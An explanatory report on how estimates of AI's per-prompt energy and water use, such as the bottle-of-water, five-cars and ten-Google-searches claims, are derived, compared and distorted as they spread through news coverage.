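# How Figures About AI's Energy Use, Water Use and Risks Spread and Become Public Belief

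## What the figures measure and how they are worked out

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centres, buildings full of computers that use electricity and, in many cases, water for cooling. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers, companies and journalists have tried to estimate how much electricity and water a chatbot uses to answer one question. Others have tried to estimate how much harm AI might do. A few of these figures are now far better known than the work they came from, and people mostly repeat them without stating the conditions they depend on, such as the model, year, place or wording of a survey question.

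In October 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a request to a chatbot uses about 3 watt-hours of electricity. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 gave either that figure or the related claim that a request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. The paper describes how such estimates then spread through social media posts until people take them for measurements. *From Perception to Action* (2026) reports a survey of 77 people, most of them regular chatbot users, in which 88.3% misjudged the energy cost of their use. Some guessed too high and others too low, so one inflated number in the press cannot explain all of the errors.

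### Energy per prompt

A prompt, or query, is one message to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer. The energy it uses is measured in watt-hours (Wh). A 1-watt device uses 1 Wh in an hour, and 1,000 Wh make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill.

A company that runs a chatbot can measure the energy its machines use in a day and divide by the number of prompts. Outsiders have to estimate energy per prompt from the size of the model and the speed of the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did this in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (February 2025), using GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, as the reference.

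Chatbots write in tokens, pieces of text about three quarters of a word long. Epoch assumed an answer of 500 tokens, roughly 400 words. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every active parameter. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and some models use only a fraction of them at a time. Epoch assumed 100 billion active parameters, so the answer takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion, or 100 trillion, operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the answer would take about a tenth of a second. Chips that serve chatbots reach perhaps 10% of their peak speed, so Epoch allowed a full second. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, an H100 draws up to 1,500 watts, and on average about 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. Running it for one second uses about 0.3 Wh.

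Several of these inputs are guesses, and Epoch leaned towards the high side with each of them. It says that other assumptions could lower the result to about 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh. The length of the text can matter more than these assumptions. If the user pastes in a document of 10,000 tokens, the estimate rises to about 2.5 Wh, and at 100,000 tokens to almost 40 Wh.

The 1,500 watts include the building's overhead. Engineers usually track that overhead separately as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a whole data centre draws divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.17 means cooling, power conversion and other overhead use an extra 0.17 kWh for every kWh of computing.

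An estimate's boundary is the line between what it counts and what it leaves out. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) used two boundaries to measure the same chatbot, Google's Gemini. The wide boundary gave 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory beside them, 0.02 for machines that stand idle in case demand jumps, and 0.02 for the building. The narrow boundary gave 0.10 Wh, because it counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, as a laboratory benchmark in effect does.

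### Water: on site, off site, withdrawn, consumed

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. This is called on-site water use. Off-site water use is the water used by the power plants that supply the electricity, chiefly for their own cooling. Making chips and servers also takes water, but per-prompt estimates generally leave it out because so little public data exists.

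Withdrawal is all the water that a user takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. The two figures are close for a cooling tower, where about 80% of the water withdrawn evaporates, but far apart for power plants. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) puts the US average for power plants at 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kWh, so confusing the two changes the number fourteenfold. The paper projects that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, about half of what the United Kingdom withdraws in a year, and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion.

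For a single request they work with consumption, and the formula is short:

water = energy × (on-site litres per kWh + PUE × off-site litres per kWh)

"Energy" here means the energy the servers use. The PUE multiplies only the off-site term because the on-site rate is already per kWh of server energy, whereas the power plant has to supply the whole building.

Their worked case is GPT-3, the OpenAI language model from 2020 whose successors went into ChatGPT. The request is medium-sized, with up to 800 words in and 150 to 300 words out, and they assume that it takes 0.004 kWh. At the average rates for Microsoft's US data centres:

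- on site: 0.004 kWh × 0.55 L/kWh = 2.2 mL
- off site: 0.004 kWh × 1.17 × 3.142 L/kWh = 14.7 mL
- in all: 16.9 mL, so a 500 mL bottle covers about 30 requests

Power generation away from the data centre accounts for about 87% of that water, so the result depends heavily on the local power supply. The rows below from Li and colleagues show this.

| Location | On-site L/kWh | PUE | Off-site L/kWh | Water per request | Requests per 500 mL |
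|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US average | 0.55 | 1.17 | 3.142 | 16.9 mL | 29.6 |
| Arizona | 1.63 | 1.18 | 4.959 | 29.9 mL | 16.7 |
| Texas | 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.287 | 7.6 mL | 65.9 |
| Washington (state) | 0.95 | 1.15 | 9.501 | 47.5 mL | 10.5 |
| Ireland | 0.02 | 1.19 | 1.476 | 7.1 mL | 70.4 |

Arizona's data centres evaporate more water on site than Washington's, but Washington's total is much higher. This is probably because hydropower supplies much of Washington's electricity, and the method counts the extra evaporation from reservoirs behind dams. In their introduction, Li and colleagues give the figure as one bottle of water for "roughly 10-50 medium-length responses", which leaves out Texas and Ireland, where a bottle covers more than 50. Headlines drop the range altogether. In June 2026, *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water* (Fadilpasic, 2026) still attributed the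 water use to a single email.

The 0.004 kWh is the weakest number in the calculation, and the result scales with it. It comes from a remark by GPT-3's developers that generating 100 pages of text takes about 0.4 kWh. The developers gave no details, and Li and colleagues suspect the figure covers only the graphics chips' energy use. They call their estimate conservative for that reason, and cite about 0.010 kWh (10 Wh) per medium-sized request for Llama 3 70B, a much smaller model from Meta.

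Other work does not support the 10 Wh figure. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, all at Microsoft, simulated the closely related Llama 3.1 70B and got a median of 0.09 Wh, less than a hundredth as much. Microsoft has an interest in low numbers, but the measurements they collected from other groups were 0.04 and 0.05 Wh. Even a benchmark that ran one request at a time, without the batching that lets a commercial service answer many users on the same chips, came to about 1 Wh. So the 16.9 mL is best read as an estimate for GPT-3 based on an energy figure that nobody has documented, and it is of little use for judging a chatbot in 2026.

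### The current figures and what each one counts

Most careful statements about ordinary text prompts now rely on four estimates from 2025. The earliest was Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 Wh and 0.000085 gallons of water, in a blog passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. Altman did not explain his method or what the figures include, and Elsworth and colleagues object that this makes the number impossible to compare with any other. The water figure converts to about 0.32 mL, or 0.95 litres per kWh. It probably leaves out off-site water, because that rate is close to the rate at which data centres evaporate water on site and far below the rate when water used by US power plants is included.

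Google's estimate of 0.24 Wh of energy and 0.26 mL of water followed in August. It is the only one of the four backed by a published measurement, and it covers only text prompts. Elsworth and colleagues left out training, the user's device and the networks outside the data centre.

Oviedo and colleagues then estimated 0.31 Wh for large models. They reasoned much as Epoch did, but instead of single values they drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, machine power and PUE, and they took the computing speed from published benchmarks. The middle half of their results runs from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. For the long answers that "reasoning" models produce when they work through a problem before replying, the median was 3.91 Wh.

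The four figures all fall between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it seems, because they cover different models and different mixes of prompts. Oviedo and colleagues themselves say that this is not a standardised comparison. Still, the agreement makes it very unlikely that an ordinary text prompt to a large commercial chatbot in 2025 used as much as 3 Wh.

Two figures from the summer of 2026 look much higher than those from 2025, but both differ from them in what they count. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from Epoch AI, gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. That includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which none of the 2025 figures include, so comparing it with 0.3 Wh doesn't show that prompts now use twice as much energy.

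The other comes from agents, AI systems that plan a task, write and run code, read the results and carry on by themselves. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his logs from the coding agent Claude Code for Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026). His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, about 12 per prompt. The model processed 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them text the agent was rereading from earlier in the same task. His central estimate is 170 kWh in total, or about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times the energy used by a median chat prompt.

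The token counts are exact, but the energy per token is estimated because Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has not published it. Hausfather's range for the energy per prompt is 60 to 290 Wh. The data also come from one heavy user, as Hausfather notes. Even the bottom of the range is about 250 times the energy of a chat prompt, which is reason to ask what kind of prompt a figure describes before using it.

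| Source | Figure | How they got it | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | 0.3 Wh, typical GPT-4o answer | Calculation from assumed model size and answer length | Chips, servers, building | Training, chip manufacture, long inputs |
| Altman, June 2025, in Willison | 0.34 Wh and about 0.32 mL, "average" query | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
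| Elsworth and colleagues, August 2025 | 0.24 Wh and 0.26 mL, median Gemini text prompt | Measurement across Google's machines | Chips, servers, idle machines, building, on-site water | Training, outside networks, user's device, off-site water |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 2025 | 0.31 Wh median; 3.91 Wh for long answers | Simulation with benchmark data | Chips, servers, building | Training, idle machines (added only to their totals) |
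| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 0.6 Wh, 100-word message to a free chatbot | Epoch AI estimate | Answering, plus a share of development | Not itemised |
| Hausfather, August 2026, in Skeptical Science | About 150 Wh per Claude Code prompt | Logged tokens × estimated energy per token | Every model call that a prompt sets off | Training, user's laptop |

Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that figures for a single training run or a single answer are no longer enough, and ask researchers to assess a model over its whole life cycle. Such an assessment would help anyone who wants to know AI's total footprint. For someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question, the relevant number is still the energy used for one answer of the kind they would get.

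### Median and mean

Google reported the median, which is the middle value when all the prompts are ranked by energy use. The mean is the total energy divided by the number of prompts. If nine prompts use 0.3 Wh each and a tenth uses 10 Wh, the median is 0.3 Wh and the mean is 1.27 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and they wanted a figure that reflects what a typical user does.

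The climate writer Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, replies that the median hides the part that matters. If a few heavy prompts account for much of the energy, the median barely reflects them. Google could easily have published the mean and the spread as well, but it published neither.

Multiplying the median energy per prompt by the number of prompts gives too small a total, as a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues shows. Their median for an ordinary prompt is 0.31 Wh, which would put a billion prompts a day at 0.31 GWh (a gigawatt-hour is a million kWh). Their own total is 0.73 GWh. Part of the difference is a 31% allowance for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. Without it, the total works out to about 0.56 Wh per prompt, which is the mean. When they made one prompt in ten a long one, the daily total rose to 1.7 GWh, although nine out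 of ten users would have noticed no change.

Google's figure is the mean energy per prompt of one model, not the energy used by the middle prompt itself. Elsworth and colleagues work out the mean energy per prompt for each of the models behind Gemini and rank the models by it. They then find which model served the middle prompt in that ranking and report that model's mean. This averages out the differences between long and short prompts to the same model. If a light model handles most of the traffic, the heavier ones can use much more energy per prompt without changing the reported figure.

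The 0.24 Wh figure is still valid for one person's ordinary use. Joshi is asking how much energy the whole service uses, which requires the total, or the mean and the number of prompts.

### The dispute over five drops

Google's water figure is 0.26 mL per prompt, about five drops, and it covers on-site water only. Elsworth and colleagues define it in their introduction as water for cooling machines and associated infrastructure, but their abstract gives the five drops without that limit. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) repeated the five drops in nearly the same words on the day of release.

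Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote the GPT-3 water paper, told The Verge that Google was "just hiding the critical information". PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* picked up the quotation and introduced Ren as one of the authors "named in the study", which a reader could easily take to mean that a member of Google's team had criticized the company. Ren co-wrote an earlier paper that Google cites.

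This report's own estimate of the missing water uses Google's published inputs and the US average rate of water use at power plants from Li and colleagues. Google's PUE is 1.09, so about 0.22 Wh of the 0.24 Wh goes to the servers.

- on site: 0.00022 kWh × 1.15 L/kWh = 0.25 mL (Google's 0.26, apart from rounding)
- off site: 0.00022 kWh × 1.09 × 3.142 L/kWh = 0.75 mL
- in all: about 1 mL, or 20 drops

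Google's data centres do not all run on average US power. The total would be about 0.6 mL at the Texas rate and about 2.5 mL at Washington's. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, the blogger Andy Masley did a similar sum and got 1.62 mL. That is higher than the total for average US power, mainly because Masley rounded Google's energy figure up to 0.3 Wh and used a rate of 4.52 litres per kWh from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

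Masley fairly complains that The Verge reported a hidden water use without saying how large it was, so readers could imagine anything up to the 50 mL that the article also mentioned. Leaving out the number made Google look worse, much as leaving out the water used by power plants had made it look better. Mukherjee (2026) also left out the number in November 2026, telling TechRadar's readers in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that researchers put the real figure "far higher". It is about four times higher, which is still around a fifth of a teaspoon.

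Ren's other objection holds up better than the charge of hiding. Google's prompt does use much less water than the old estimate, but Google overstated the difference. Elsworth and colleagues wrote that 0.26 mL was orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL. The 50 mL is the top of the range for GPT-3, the Washington case, and most of it is off-site water, which Google had not counted. *Google study directly measures electricity water use and greenhouse emissions* points out that the 45 mL comes from the French company Mistral, for a 400-token answer, in an assessment that also covered training. The gap is smaller when the same kinds of water are compared. On-site water for GPT-3 at the US average was 2.2 mL, about eight times Google's 0.26 mL. On-site and off-site water together came to 16.9 mL, about 17 times Google's roughly 1 mL.

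The carbon figure in the same paper involves a comparable choice. Google reports 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt after crediting itself for the clean electricity it buys, which lowers its 2024 emissions rate from 345 grams per kWh to 94. The energy figure involves no such choice, which is one reason energy is the easiest of the three to compare between companies.

### Why outsiders have to estimate

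Most of this arguing would be unnecessary if companies published their own measurements, but for several years they disclosed less. Luccioni and colleagues sorted 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025 by whether the developer had reported energy or emissions directly, had released enough for others to work them out (the computing used in training, or the model itself), or had given nothing usable. Direct reporting peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. It fell sharply once commercial chatbots became popular, and by the first quarter of 2025 developers of most new models gave nothing usable.

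They also found that in May 2025, 84% of language-model usage (counted in tokens) on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models, went to models with no environmental disclosure. Another 14% went to models with indirect disclosure and 2% to models with direct disclosure. The 84% covers developers' traffic on one platform, which does not include people typing into the ChatGPT app, and they classified models largely by what their makers revealed about training. It does not mean that 84% of all AI use is undocumented.

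Altman, Mistral and Google made their statements soon afterwards, within about three months of one another. These helped, but only Google described its measurement method in enough detail for others to repeat the calculation. In August 2026 Hausfather still had to rely on outsiders' assumptions about Claude Code's energy use per token, as Epoch had for GPT-4o. Hausfather had exact token counts, though, while Epoch also had to assume the length of a typical answer.

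### Where risk figures come from

Figures about the dangers of AI are either people's judgements or counts, not meter readings. The judgements include the probabilities of human extinction that researchers give in surveys. The counts cover either test runs in which a model did something harmful or reported incidents.

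## How a range becomes one figure: the bottle of water and the five cars

The most repeated claim about AI's environmental impact is that one ChatGPT prompt uses a bottle of water. It comes from two separate estimates. Li and colleagues first posted their paper on GPT-3 in April 2023. It estimates that the model uses a 500 mL bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on where and when it runs. On 18 September 2024, the Washington Post published an estimate that GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model, uses 519 mL to write a single 100-word email. Shaolei Ren worked on both estimates, and both are roughly a bottle, so journalists and readers have often treated them as one finding. Per response, the GPT-4 figure is 10 to 50 times higher.

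### How the conditions fell away

Ren discussed the water research with reporters from the start, including in The Markup's interview *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023), from the same month as the preprint. The range soon changed as people repeated it. When Goedecke collected examples in October 2024 for *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml*, the common version was 5 to 50 responses per bottle, which doubles the worst-case water use per response.

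The Post's article, by Pranshu Verma and Shelly Tan, opened with a graphic of the bottle, which was all that many people saw. They explained in the text that Ren had done the calculation for GPT-4 at an average American data centre, assuming 140 Wh per email, and that much of the water went to generating electricity.

Masley's *I might have found the specific way* collects the headlines that followed. The next day Tom's Hardware wrote of "up to 3 bottles" for 100 words. That figure probably comes from the Washington State case, where the same energy would take about 1.5 litres of water. TechRepublic's headline, *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, omitted the model and the place, and changed writing an email to sending one. A week after the Post article, FlowingData's *Energy used to generate an email with AI* (2024) attributed the whole bottle to cooling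 data centres. At the rates Ren used, cooling accounts for only about 70 mL of the 519 mL, and power plants for the rest.

Fortune credited the Post and kept the model, the amount and the length of the email, but it presented the number as something that reporting "finds", and readers could not tell that it rested on an assumed energy use. Masley's list also includes the fact-checking site Snopes, in January 2025, and Newsweek, in February 2026. Masley also says that hundreds of the most popular short videos on the subject repeated the claim, though this is an impression, not a count. One widely viewed TikTok did end by telling viewers that every prompt uses a bottle.

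The claim was still circulating in several forms in mid-2026. On 13 June Fadilpasic reported in BGR a "new finding" that one medium-sized GPT-3 query takes 500 mL. The source, the journal version of Li and colleagues' paper, gives 10 to 50 such queries for that amount. On 18 June Space Daily's *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* (2026) repeated the Post's figure of a bottle per 100-word email. Two weeks later Space Daily's *AI feels weightless, but it's thirsty* (2026) gave the GPT-3 range with its warning about location. Neither article misquotes its source, but their figures differ by at least a factor of ten. On 25 July the site ran *Why is ChatGPT drinking bottles of fresh water to answer your questions* (Kiran Journals, 2026), on disputes over data centres in Uruguay, Chile and the United States. Its headline mentions bottles, but its text gives no figure per prompt.

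### Where the 519 mL came from

Ren used the same water formula as for GPT-3, with the same average US rates of 0.55 litres on site and 3.142 litres off site per kWh:

0.14 kWh × (0.55 + 3.142) L/kWh ≈ 0.52 L

This short version leaves out the PUE of 1.17. Applying the PUE to 140 Wh would give 592 mL, so the 140 Wh almost certainly includes the building's overhead. With about 123 Wh at the server and 144 Wh for the whole building, the full formula gives 519 mL. The water rates are the same in both estimates, so the rise from 16.9 mL to 519 mL comes entirely from raising the server energy from 4 Wh to about 123 Wh.

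The Post did not explain the 140 Wh. Masley tried to work it out from things Ren had said and written elsewhere, and the result is Masley's inference, since Ren had not published a method for the Post's figure:

1. In a podcast interview Ren said that writing two emails with GPT-4 takes enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. A mile takes about 273 Wh, so one email takes about 137 Wh.
2. Ren described this as an interpolation from small open models, using the common belief that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters.
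3. Ren also mentioned Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. A later paper from Ren's group gives 17 Wh for a 500-word page from that model, or 5.1 Wh for an email of 150 words.
4. GPT-4 would have about 26 times as many parameters, and 26 × 5.1 Wh is 133 Wh.
5. Ren spoke of emails of 100 to 200 words. Masley supposes that the Post's reporters kept only the lower number.

Masley argues that four errors inflated the figure. First, according to a 2023 leak, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. About 280 billion would be active at a time, so it should use 4 times as much energy as Llama 3 70B, not 26 times. Masley also thinks that Ren's group overstated the energy needed for longer answers by a factor of 1.5, and that the Post overstated it by another 1.5 by using the energy for 150 words as the energy for 100. Finally, the Llama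 measurements came from a research set-up, and a later Microsoft paper suggests that such measurements can overstate the energy used in commercial service by 4 to 20 times. Multiplied together, these errors would make the figure 54 to 270 times too high and the true value 0.5 to 2.6 Wh.

Ren has since given a different account. In an email to Sentient, a news site that covers food and farming, Ren attributed the energy estimate to EcoLogits, a public online calculator, as it stood in mid-2024. Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use* does not include the calculation, but a paper that Ren co-wrote a few months after the Post's article makes it possible to try one. Shumba, Tshekiso and colleagues (2024), in *A Water Efficiency Dataset for African Data Centers*, took 232 Wh from EcoLogits for a GPT-4 email of 250 tokens. That is 0.93 Wh per token, and 100 words are about 133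 tokens:

- at the server: 133 × 0.93 Wh ≈ 124 Wh
- with the overhead of an average Microsoft data centre in the US: 124 × 1.17 ≈ 145 Wh
- water at US average rates: about 523 mL

The Post printed 140 Wh and 519 mL. Futurism repeated the same collaboration's estimate that if one in ten working Americans wrote one such email a week, the emails would use 435 million litres of water and 121,517 MWh of electricity a year. Those totals also work out to 145 Wh per 519 mL. Ren has not confirmed these steps, and the calculator may have changed between mid-2024 and November, when Shumba and colleagues used it. But EcoLogits fits the published numbers better than Masley's explanation does, and it doesn't require guessing that a word count was misreported.

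If so, the main faults were different from the ones Masley lists. EcoLogits measures the energy that open models use, fits a curve relating that energy to their number of parameters, and extends the curve to closed models, whose sizes it takes from leaks. Shumba and colleagues write that it considers a range of active parameters for mixture-of-experts models, so it did not simply ignore GPT-4's design. But it had to extend the curve a long way, and it gave GPT-4 about 89 times the energy of Llama 3 70B, although GPT-4 supposedly has only 25 times as many parameters in total. It also ignored batching, the sharing of chips between many users. Masley's parameter ratio probably fitted by coincidence, since Shumba and colleagues took their Llama email figure of about 10 Wh from a different source, and 232 Wh happens to be 23 times that.

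Others besides Ren trusted the calculator. In early 2025 Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* checked a social media claim based on EcoLogits, which then gave 55 Wh for a single tweet written with GPT-4. Anne-Laure Ligozat, a computer science professor, told the fact-checkers that the method was sound and the order of magnitude consistent with scientific publications, but warned that the uncertainty was high. The calculator displayed a warning about low precision for closed models, and according to RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models* its makers later added minimum and maximum values. Shumba and colleagues called their results "first-order estimates". The figure "519 mL" omits these cautions and looks accurate to the millilitre.

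### Checks that needed no inside information

Masley's simplest argument against the 140 Wh figure does not depend on how Ren arrived at it. The servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kW, so one short email would have to occupy a whole server for about 50 seconds to use 140 Wh. In practice, a server answers many people at once and takes a few seconds over each reply.

Others had tried similar checks much earlier. On 6 October 2024, less than three weeks after the Post's article, a Belgian science podcast put the energy for a 100-word email at 70 Wh, half the Post's figure. Stevens (2024), in *Quickpost*, calculated that if ChatGPT writes the email in ten seconds, it would have to draw 25 kW, while the grid connection at Stevens's home allows 9 kW.

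In January 2025 an OpenAI employee who blogs as hauntsaninja compared the energy with the price in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (hauntsaninja, 2025). At an assumed 6 cents per kWh, 0.14 kWh of electricity costs 0.84 cents. OpenAI was charging software developers 0.06 to 0.12 cents for an email's worth of text, so it would have spent 7 to 14 dollars on electricity for every dollar it earned. This comparison is a little unfair, because the prices are for GPT-4o, a cheaper model than the GPT-4 in the Post's article. hauntsaninja estimates that prices had fallen by a factor of six since GPT-4's launch. At the launch price the email would have cost about 0.72 cents, still less than the electricity alone. So 0.14 kWh was implausible for GPT-4 in 2024 as well, though by a smaller margin than hauntsaninja's headline factor of 1,000.

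With no published method to examine, the critics had to guess at the error, and some also mixed up the two estimates. hauntsaninja could not find the 140 Wh in the GPT-3 paper and guessed that the Post had pulled a multiplier "from a hat". Goedecke listed the Post among outlets claiming a bottle per 5 to 50 responses, which understates the Post's claim. He also accused Li and colleagues of mistaking energy per page for energy per request. In the current version of their paper, they say they chose 0.004 kWh per request on purpose, to allow for reading the user's input and for the parts of the server other than the graphics chips.

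### Splitting the gap with Google's figure

The Post's figure is about 2,000 times Google's 2025 figure of 0.26 mL for the median Gemini prompt. The gap combines differences in energy per prompt and in water per unit of energy, which are multiplied to give water per prompt.

| | GPT-4 email, Washington Post, 2024 | Median Gemini prompt, Google, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 140 Wh | 0.24 Wh | about 580 |
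| Water per kWh | 3.7 L (on site and off site) | 1.1 L (on site only) | about 3.4 |
| Water | 519 mL | 0.26 mL | about 2,000 |

Google did leave out power plants, as people who defend the bottle point out, but that explains only the factor of 3.4. People who say the bottle was 2,000 times too high wrongly treat a narrower boundary as an error in Ren's estimate.

Not all of the 580-fold difference is an error. Google reports that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. If OpenAI's systems had improved as much, a factor of about 18 would remain. This is only a rough guide, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how its efficiency changed, and the two prompts are of different kinds.

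### What Ren says now

In May 2026 Ren said that the GPT-4 figure reflected conditions at the time and rested on assumptions, and that nobody should apply it to chatbots in general or to today's more efficient systems. Sentient quotes the same statement. Ren's new figure for an average chatbot prompt is about 15 mL, of which about 5 mL evaporates at the data centre. This is close to the 16.9 mL that Li and colleagues calculated for GPT-3. At 15 mL per prompt, a 500 mL bottle covers about 33 prompts, which is back within the original range of 10 to 50.

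Even 15 mL is probably too high for an ordinary text prompt. At US average rates, that much water corresponds to about 4 Wh, more than ten times the 2025 estimates from Google, OpenAI and Epoch AI. According to Sentient, EcoLogits now gives 6.11 mL for an email written with ChatGPT. Adding power-plant water to Google's measurement gives about 1 mL. The estimates still differ by a factor of 15, but they now range from a fifth of a teaspoon to a tablespoon.

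Ren's statement also lost a condition when it was repeated. In July 2026, in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Masley said that the researcher behind the statistic "no longer agrees with the statistic at all", though it had seemed reasonable at the time (Bateman and Masley (2026), in *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*). Ren told Sentient, more narrowly, that 519 mL was the best possible estimate given the information available in 2024 and is now out of date. Ren has not said that the figure was wrong for GPT-4 at the time, though the server and price checks suggest that it was.

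Ren remains more worried than Masley about AI's overall water use, for reasons that do not depend on the bottle. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), including Ren, concede in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that the annual totals are fairly modest: in 2030 US data centres might withdraw 0.6 to 1.1% as much water as public systems do. But on the hottest days a data centre's demand often reaches six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times, and local systems have to be able to meet that peak. One developer asked for 6 million gallons (about 23 million litres) a day in Newton County, Georgia, possibly all the spare supply there, and a representative of the water authority replied that "we just don't have the water".

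Han and colleagues estimate that if data centres keep using as much water per unit of computing as in 2024, they will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. If water use per unit of computing falls by 10% a year, the need drops to between 227 and 604 million. A figure per prompt can't show this need, because it averages over the whole year and every location. Ren's argument about Newton County therefore doesn't depend on the bottle claim.

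### The five cars

Five years before the Post's article, a figure about carbon emissions had lost its conditions in much the same way. In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text). They estimated the emissions from training several language models and from a neural architecture search, an automated procedure that tries many model designs to find a better one. Google had recently run such a search to improve the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Assuming average US electricity, typical AI hardware and a data centre of average efficiency, Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2 equivalent, about five times what a car emits over its lifetime, fuel included.

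The same paper reported a training run that emitted 26 pounds, about 12 kg. The search emitted about 24,000 times as much, and developers rarely run such searches, partly because they can reuse the result in many later models. The paper's intended readers, other AI researchers, would have known this. One of its authors then publicised it in a widely shared tweet that included the table with the five-cars comparison. MIT Technology Review and Forbes, among others, covered the paper, and people came to treat the comparison as the emissions from training any AI model. This account comes from Luccioni and colleagues, including Strubell, so it is partly the originator's own version of events. They also found that 9 of the 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that they examined in 2025 still applied the comparison to training a large language model.

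The 284-tonne estimate was also wrong for the search itself. In 2021 David Patterson, Joseph Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-sized models, but Google had tested the candidate designs on a much smaller task. That accounts for a factor of about 19, and the rest comes from Google's chips and data centres, which were more efficient than the averages used in the 2019 estimate. Google has an interest in a low number, but it had run the search and knew what hardware it had used. By its figures, the search emitted about a twentieth of one car's lifetime emissions.

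Since then, training emissions for the largest models have risen far above those of five cars. Google reports 1,248 tonnes for training its Gemma family of open models, equal to about 22 cars, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, equal to about 200. People who repeat the five-car claim about a current large model, usually to criticize AI, therefore greatly understate its training emissions, while the same claim about a small model overstates them thousands of times over. Training the Llama 3 family emitted nearly a million times as much as the 12 kg run in the 2019 paper.

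## How a guess gains authority by citation: ten Google searches

The claim that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search spread differently from the bottle-of-water claim. The number hardly changed, but people came to credit it to more authoritative sources. Within eight months, readers were seeing a doctoral candidate's rough estimate presented as the finding of an energy agency, a research institute and an investment bank, none of which had measured anything. The estimate rests on a remark about money, a 2009 blog post and a guess at how many servers ChatGPT needed in its third month.

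### A remark about cost

In February 2023, just after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, Reuters looked into what it would cost Google to do the same. Inquirer Business (2023) reprinted the story as *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem*. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters that answering someone with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary keyword search. He expected fine-tuning to bring the expense down soon, and called the cost of running the models "a couple year problem at worst". The story is about money and mentions electricity only once, as a further expense on top of the chips.

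Even as a cost ratio, ten was uncertain. The same story gives Morgan Stanley's estimate that a search cost Google about a fifth of a cent. Two weeks earlier, writing for the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Ahmad (2023) had put the computing cost of a ChatGPT query at 0.36 cents, less than twice as much, in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*. Sam Altman had put the cost at a couple of cents or more per conversation, which would make the ratio ten or higher, but one conversation can contain many queries.

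A cost ratio is also an energy ratio only if electricity makes up the same share of both costs. For ChatGPT that share was small. Patel and Ahmad priced a graphics chip at $1 an hour, and the chip with its part of the server draws at most about 0.8 kW, or about 8 cents of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kWh. Hennessy did not say how much of a search's cost was electricity.

### Google's figure from 2009

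The 0.3 Wh figure for a search comes from a post on Google's official blog by Urs Hölzle, then its senior vice president of operations (Google, 2009). He was responding to a claim that a typical search used half the energy of boiling a kettle and produced 7 grams of CO2. Hölzle wrote that the average search used 0.0003 kWh, including work done beforehand such as building the index, and produced 0.2 grams of CO2. The Sunday Times then clarified its article on the subject and accepted Google's calculation.

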